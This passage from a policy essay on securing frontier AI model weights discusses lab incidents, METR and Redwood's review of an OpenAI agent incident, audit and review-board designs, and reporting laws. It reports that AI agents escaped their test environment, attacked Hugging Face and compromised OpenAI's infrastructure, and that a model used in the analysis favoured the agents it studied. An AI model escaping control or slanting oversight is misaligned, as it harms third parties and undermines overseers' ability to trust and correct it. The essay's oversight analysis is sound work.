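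The fourth incident involved a possible insider. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden microphone could record discussions of security measures, research plans or who has access to what, though it couldn't capture the weights themselves. If the accusation is true, it supports the case for the office sweeps that Anthropic planned in 2024.

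In each of the three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company itself gave the assurance that the weights were safe. The companies are in the best position to know, and they may well be right every time. However, Microsoft was also in the best position to explain its own intrusion, and it later had to correct the explanation it published.

### A delay for the sake of security

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

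The delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than anything in a framework, because the company gave up time in a race with its competitors. It was also right to delay training, not just release. By contrast, Brad Smith knew of no change to Microsoft's revenue projections resulting from its reforms.

The training delay may be only a modest setback, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic also set the delay as a number of weeks, so the end of the delay doesn't show that the security work is finished. Six weeks is very short compared with the years that RAND thought some SL5 measures would take.

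### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Outsiders check some of what AI companies say. Ordinary compliance audits test whether a company meets general security standards, but they can miss serious weaknesses, as the DigiNotar case showed. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research carried out something closer to an incident review. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control.

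In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail, so readers can judge whether it is a good model for other reviews.

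Two METR employees and one from Redwood, working under contract to METR, did the work. They agreed on the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, within seven weeks of the attack, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board took more than seven months to complete its review of the Microsoft intrusion.

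The agreement limited them to seven questions about how the agents had behaved. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the dates, which Fortune gives as 7 to 13 July. METR wrote that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the records it saw came from 7 July or later.

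The exclusions matter more for model weights than the questions do. The investigators were not to assess:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security compromise had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had developed during training

OpenAI had said publicly that agents went on to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. That compromise was also out of scope, though it is probably the most important part of the story for anyone worried about theft.

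Within those limits, the investigators had good access. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. However, they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request data from the company. Nor could they run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from use, even by its own researchers. Such restrictions make a model harder to steal, but they also stopped the investigators from testing how this one behaves.

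The extra visits produced much better evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 agent records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then tried to trace a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages back to agents in those records, and concluded that they had records for the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A future board could use a similar check to look for missing records rather than just taking a company's word.

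OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than a hundred. METR wrote that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on other parts of the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

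### Was the scope too narrow?

On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* welcomed the review but called the team much too small and the scope much too narrow. The commenter also asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating what the agents had done to OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary.

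Other commenters replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their data fell short, and that it may have been protecting research secrets about an unreleased model. One thought the report was limited but much better than only the company's version. METR had explained in the report that OpenAI ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came that day, and that the agents' records supported this. METR also said that bringing in independent researchers early was very valuable and the exercise set an excellent precedent.

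The critics have the better argument about scope. The dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that can choose the subject of a review can keep the most embarrassing questions out of it without withholding any documents. METR seems to want broader investigations too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's call for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and be able to run the models involved and study their training data, neither of which the investigators at OpenAI could do.

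METR took no payment, which removed one pressure on its independence, but it still depends on companies to let it in. METR wrote in a footnote that the investigators knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this had influenced some of their choices in drafting and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board also relied on Microsoft's cooperation, but Microsoft did not choose the board's questions, and the board did not need Microsoft's goodwill to get its next case.

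The critics also objected to the use of AI in the analysis. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR reported that the model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and that its analysis often favored the agents it was studying. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. With more time, they could have checked more by hand, and using models from other companies might have reduced the conflict of interest. But they could not have done a comparable analysis in six days without AI.

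### METR at Anthropic

METR's next inspection was longer and more open-ended. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. That is about 140 working days, compared with 18 on site at OpenAI. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

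Anthropic gave METR test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and about fifteen interviews. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It could not try the unreleased models, though *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to. Brinsa also reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but that the access was better than METR had expected.

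Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This rough estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they rested on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than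 would be ideal. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since any competitor would value a method that doubles the speed of research. The case for redaction would be even stronger in a security review, where the details could help a thief. The public would probably have to accept an inspector's conclusions about weight protection on less evidence than METR could publish here, so it would matter a great deal who chose the inspector.

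Anthropic has given up a little control over who reviews it. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help to choose its directors, to request external reviews of its risk reports. The trust must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, so managers cannot simply pick whoever is likely to be most favourable. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so this arrangement is much less independent than having the public or the government choose the reviewer.

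Private access is useful even when the public sees little of the evidence. For example, Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that this claim was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

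The difference matters because doubling the rate of progress was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, and the company itself had shown METR the fuller version, but the public wording sounded more definite than the company's private view. Companies' statements about their security may have the same gap, and no outsider has published a similar comparison for them.

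| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How agents behaved in one incident | Whether AI is speeding up research |
| Investigators | Three | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Time | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 agent records; more than 70,000 messages and files; nine researchers | Test scores, computing and staffing data; about fifteen interviews |
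| Models they could not run | The main model in the attack | Unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free use of models |
| Company's redactions | Little of importance, according to METR | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Tested defences against state theft | No | No |

Neither inspection tested whether a state could steal the weights. At Anthropic, METR studied the pace of research, and test scores and staffing figures would not reveal a theft. At OpenAI, the agreement excluded the relevant questions, so the report cannot show whether the agents that compromised the company's infrastructure could have reached its weights. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that it had engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help improve its defences. CrowdStrike has the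 right expertise, but it was advising OpenAI while checking its findings.

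## Could a review board judge AI companies' defences

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded the questions that matter most for weight theft. A board with legal powers could still ask those questions, but it would need enough access and expertise to answer them, and it would begin only after something had gone wrong. Several industries have used other kinds of oversight that start earlier for decades.

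### What other industries' rules achieved

RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American programmes that push companies to meet security standards in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They counted seven programmes, but their overview lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence contracts, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at an AI company at the time. A change of administration made some federal officials reluctant to take part.

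They concluded that a programme needs four things, and found cases where each was weak:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The US health department's team for investigating breaches of medical records shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.
- **Security requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
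- **Checks on compliance.** The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found failings as basic as missing two-factor login.
- **Enforcement.** The electricity industry's standards body could not compel power companies to follow its rules until Congress gave it that authority in 2005.

The chemical programme has since lapsed. Congress let its legal authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it.

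From these cases Mitch and colleagues developed four options for AI:

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law binds all developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
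| Industry certification | Companies join voluntarily and accept shared rules | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence, testers and staff vetting | Low | Low | Light |

Under the strictest option, developers would report serious security incidents within 72 hours and summarise lesser ones every quarter. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. The standards would broadly aim at SL3 and SL4, so even this option might not stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The federal-use option would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret data. RAND found in 2024 that no company could reach SL5, so unless that has changed, agencies would have to relax the rule or do without the models.

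The ratings are the researchers' judgement. They could not say which programmes worked best because they found too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. None of their options includes a board that investigates after an incident, although the first option's reporting rules would give such a board cases to review.

### Audits, inspections and tests

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that private auditors with access to confidential information should examine frontier developers. They wanted audits of whole companies, because a company can defend its public product well and its stored weights badly. Their four levels differ in how much the auditors take on trust:

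| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
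| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody knows about yet |

They recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet.

These levels mostly measure how sure auditors can be that the company isn't misleading them. But an honest company could show auditors everything it had and still have a state intruder in its network that nobody had noticed. Auditors could help by checking who can copy the weights and whether the logs are complete, but a favourable audit would not show that the weights were still secret.

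Penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break in, measures defences more directly. Mitch and colleagues suggested using government testers, who can draw on classified intelligence to imitate a particular state's methods. Government testers can also spend longer on a test. CISA's once spent eight months on a federal agency, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three months. But CISA lost some of these staff in early 2025, and AI companies may not want government hackers near their secrets. A test can also show only that defences are inadequate. If the testers fail to reach the weights, a better-resourced team might still succeed.

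Britain has tried permanent inspection. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British government. The staff worked for Huawei, so in 2014 the government added an oversight board led by a senior British cybersecurity official. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in how Huawei built software and no material progress on problems it had raised a year earlier. It offered only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks.

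This is encouraging evidence that inspectors on a company's payroll can produce unwelcome findings if an outside body supervises them and publishes the results. However, Huawei still had not fixed the problems. The centre also had an easier job than inspectors at an AI company would, because it looked for flaws in products, while they would have to watch a live network that changes every day.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal regulator (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Developers would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that the body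 should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week after the announcement, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing support.

A check 30 days before launch comes too late to protect the weights, because a thief can take them during training. The body could set security rules for earlier stages, but its members would fund it, which could lead to weak rules. A federal audit in 2019 found gaps in the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards, which did not fully cover recognised best practice.

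### What a board would add

An auditor needs criteria, and Mitch and colleagues described AI security standards as underdeveloped. A board can work without a finished standard, because it starts from what went wrong and asks which decisions led to it. It can trace those decisions through the company, its suppliers and the government. Brundage and colleagues also propose extra audits after serious incidents, but an auditor who had approved the defences before a theft would be investigating their own mistake, a conflict that a separate board would not have.

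Interest in investigations grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls. At an event that August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents" (LawAI, 2026). Investigators would need subpoena power to be effective, because a company that had lost its weights would have a strong incentive to limit what outsiders saw.

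A board might also improve decisions before any theft, because an executive who put off replacing an old login system would know that investigators might one day ask why. But this could backfire if staff responded by putting less in writing.

The best argument against relying on a board is that the theft of a model cannot be undone. Aviation investigators can prevent the next crash because airlines fly the same types of aircraft thousands of times a day. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the first theft could be the worst. If a board took six months to report, the thief would have had that long to use the model, and the developer might already be using the same defences to protect a stronger one.

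That is a good reason to have other measures besides a board, but a weaker reason to have no board at all, because other developers may share the weakness that the thief exploited, and state groups come back. Hackers linked to the Microsoft intrusion had targeted login secrets for more than a decade. But if a government could afford only one of these measures, penetration testing would probably protect the weights better.

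### Five obstacles

The most basic problem is that nobody has confirmed a theft for a board to review. As an invented example, suppose five developers each face a 10 percent chance of theft every year, and one theft in ten is confirmed. Over five years, thieves would steal an average of 2.5 models (5 × 5 × 0.1), but the chance of at least one confirmed case would be only 22 percent (1 − 0.99²⁵). A board that had to wait for proof would probably have nothing to review while the thefts it was meant to prevent continued. The board would therefore need authority to act on suspicion and to review near misses.

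Secrecy is a harder problem, because thieves could also learn from a report that showed other developers how an intruder got in. The SingHealth inquiry offers a partial solution. Its published report left out the technical details but still explained why a manager had waited to raise the alarm. Findings about decisions usually reveal less to attackers than findings about software. For sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggested letting inspectors read it only on the company's premises, and giving full reports to directors and in some cases regulators while the public gets a summary.

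Companies may also use lawyers to keep material confidential, as Microsoft did with its plans to correct its blog post. National Law Review advises AI companies to consider a "privileged" risk assessment, which is protected by legal confidentiality, before any subpoena arrives. A law could require companies to hand over the underlying facts regardless of who commissioned the work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors draw adverse conclusions about a company that refuses access without a good reason. This seems fair if someone neutral can settle disputes.

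Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would only require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people. Aviation law is stricter for outside experts on special boards of inquiry, who may have no financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident, according to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, a copy of the statute. That rule would still allow a competitor's executive to serve, so an AI board would need a broader one.

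A review board could find most of the expertise it needs outside AI companies, because investigating a theft would mostly involve stolen logins, network traffic, hardware and dishonest employees. Banks, defence contractors and intelligence agencies employ many people who understand these subjects and have no stake in an AI company. AI engineers could advise the board on narrow questions without voting on its findings.

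A government can also stop an inconvenient investigation, as the US government did when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board. It could be more tempted to do so after a weight theft, because one of its agencies might have known of the threat and failed to warn the company. Fixed terms, a permanent staff, a separate budget and a law requiring the board to open a case whenever a developer reported a suspected theft would all help. None of these is foolproof, as the lapse of the chemical programme shows. A body funded by industry would be safer from a hostile minister but would depend on the companies it judged.

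Finally, a board may find no AI company that protects its model weights well enough to serve as a standard for the others. The case against Microsoft rested largely on what other cloud providers were already doing. If no AI developer can stop a determined state, a board can't fault one for failing to do what its competitors do.

The board could still compare individual measures. If one developer strictly limited outgoing data and another required several approvals for every copy, the board could conclude that both measures were practical. It could also hold a company to its own public claims, or borrow standards from organisations that guard nuclear material or classified files. Where no feasible defence existed, the board should say so and ask why the company had trained a model it could not protect, which would be fairer than asking why it had failed to stop the theft.

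### Near misses and reviews of the whole industry

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals as industries that already collect incident reports. In December 2025 the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called for a national database of AI incidents, as Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported. Companies would have to report incidents involving deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Reporting near misses would be voluntary, according to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*. Under these rules, a company might not have to report a theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

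Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected in the same article that overly broad rules could burden developers and produce reports of little value. For weights, a short list of events would avoid most of that:

- an outsider takes control of an account that can copy the weights
- someone opens a set of fake weights that the company has planted as a trap
- more data leaves a protected site than the company can explain
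- an employee tries to copy weights without the required approvals

Each of these should be rare at a well-run company, and each would leave evidence while it was still fresh.

A board could start with cases that are already public, such as the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal forum and Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic. Both companies said their models were safe, but no outside investigator has published a check of either claim. These cases would also let the board practise on incidents where nobody seems to have lost a model.

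A review board could also ask every frontier developer the same questions at once, such as how many accounts can copy a complete set of weights, how long a slow theft would take, and who would notice. Reviews of single breaches lack a comparison group, and this would provide one, because some of the companies would presumably have resisted similar attacks. Mitch and colleagues suggested publishing annual findings without naming companies, but with so few developers, readers could often guess which company was meant. It might be safer to publish a list of the defences that at least one developer had made work, and give each company its own results in private.

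### What the law would trigger now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Weight theft counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model and used it quietly for espionage, the theft would not trigger a report under that definition.

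New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, borrows heavily from California's law. It generally gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer may instead follow a federal rule that the state has accepted as equivalent. Neither state's law creates a body like the NTSB.

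The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on an uncertain definition. It notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and has not said whether it reported its agent's breach of an Australian government portal. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific about weights. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days.

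The American proposal that best fits weight theft is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. It covers unauthorised access to weights, and the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to AllMind AI's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. Developers would have seven days to report. They could face fines of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate offence, as PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* explains. The bill would shield the reports from public disclosure, which should make companies more candid, but the public would learn little unless someone else investigated.

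Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine incident reporting and outside audits with emergency powers. It would also override state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A commentator on LessWrong warned in *Congress moves at tech pace* that nothing in the bill ties this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could survive, and developers might have no reporting rules. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the bill or either of the two review board proposals had become law. DiMolfetta reported the bipartisan review board proposal alongside plans for closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

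Dario Amodei's proposals would mostly apply before an incident. In July 2026 he wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. These evaluators could be very useful to a later investigation because they would already know the company's systems and could make sure nobody deleted the evidence.

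### A suspected theft, step by step

Suppose Congress has created a board with subpoena power and permanent staff. The NSA tells a Californian developer that a foreign military laboratory seems to be running the developer's newest model, which has a trillion parameters and takes up one terabyte. The developer searches its research network and finds an intruder who has been there for 120 days and controls an account that can read the weights. Hardware limits data leaving the network to 1 megabit per second. The developer deletes traffic records after 90 days, and the remaining records include 30 gigabytes of traffic that nobody can explain.

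| By | What the board needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Notice of the incident; an order to preserve logs, affected machines, door records and staff messages; one contact in the response team | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Day 30 | Complete copies of the records; interviews with engineers; staff cleared to see the intelligence; proof that the data limit worked | The developer, its suppliers and the NSA |
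| Day 180 | Records of past security decisions; comparable answers from other developers; results of a test that repeats the attack; permission to publish | The developer, its competitors and government agencies |

The board should do very little on day 1, because interviews would get in the way while the company is removing the intruder. But the preservation order can't wait, because routine deletion destroys another day of traffic records every day. OPM wiped a device that investigators later wanted, and a developer under pressure could easily do the same by accident. The NSA would have to preserve its evidence too.

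The law might not help the board hear about the case so early. If nobody has died or been injured, the theft doesn't meet California's definition. A developer that signed the EU code would have five days to tell officials in Brussels, so those officials might find out before any investigator in the United States.

By day 30 the board could estimate how much the intruder might have taken. At 1 megabit per second, up to 324 gigabytes could have left during the 30 days with no records. Adding the 30 unexplained gigabytes brings the total to 354 gigabytes. That is more than enough for the 125-gigabyte partial copy, which would take less than twelve days to send, but not for the whole model or even the 500-gigabyte version with four bits per parameter.

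The result conflicts with the NSA's warning. If the foreign laboratory has the complete model, most of it must have left some other way. Someone might have carried a copy out or taken it from another site, or the hardware limit might have failed. The NSA could also be wrong, and the laboratory might be running a model distilled from the original's answers. The board would have to pursue all of these possibilities, and should not let the company settle on the network intrusion just because the company found it first. Microsoft published a theory about its stolen key too soon and had to withdraw it.

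Brundage and colleagues described statistical signatures that auditors could use to confirm that a company had deployed the model they had tested. Investigators might adapt these signatures to compare the foreign model with the original. But they would need enough of the foreign model's outputs, which the NSA might not have or might refuse to share, and further training by the thief could make the match less clear. Meanwhile, the board should privately warn other developers about the intruder's methods, without waiting for a final report.

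By day 180 the board might still not know whether anyone had stolen the weights, just as the Cyber Safety Review Board never learned how Microsoft lost its key. The new board could still establish who decided to keep traffic records for only 90 days, why an account on the research network could read the weights, and whether anyone objected. It should let the developer correct factual errors but not veto conclusions, and it should publish its confidence in each finding. It could also tell every developer to keep traffic records for much longer. If this company had kept them for the full 120 days, and they had shown only those 30 unexplained gigabytes, the board could have ruled out even the partial copy leaving by that route.
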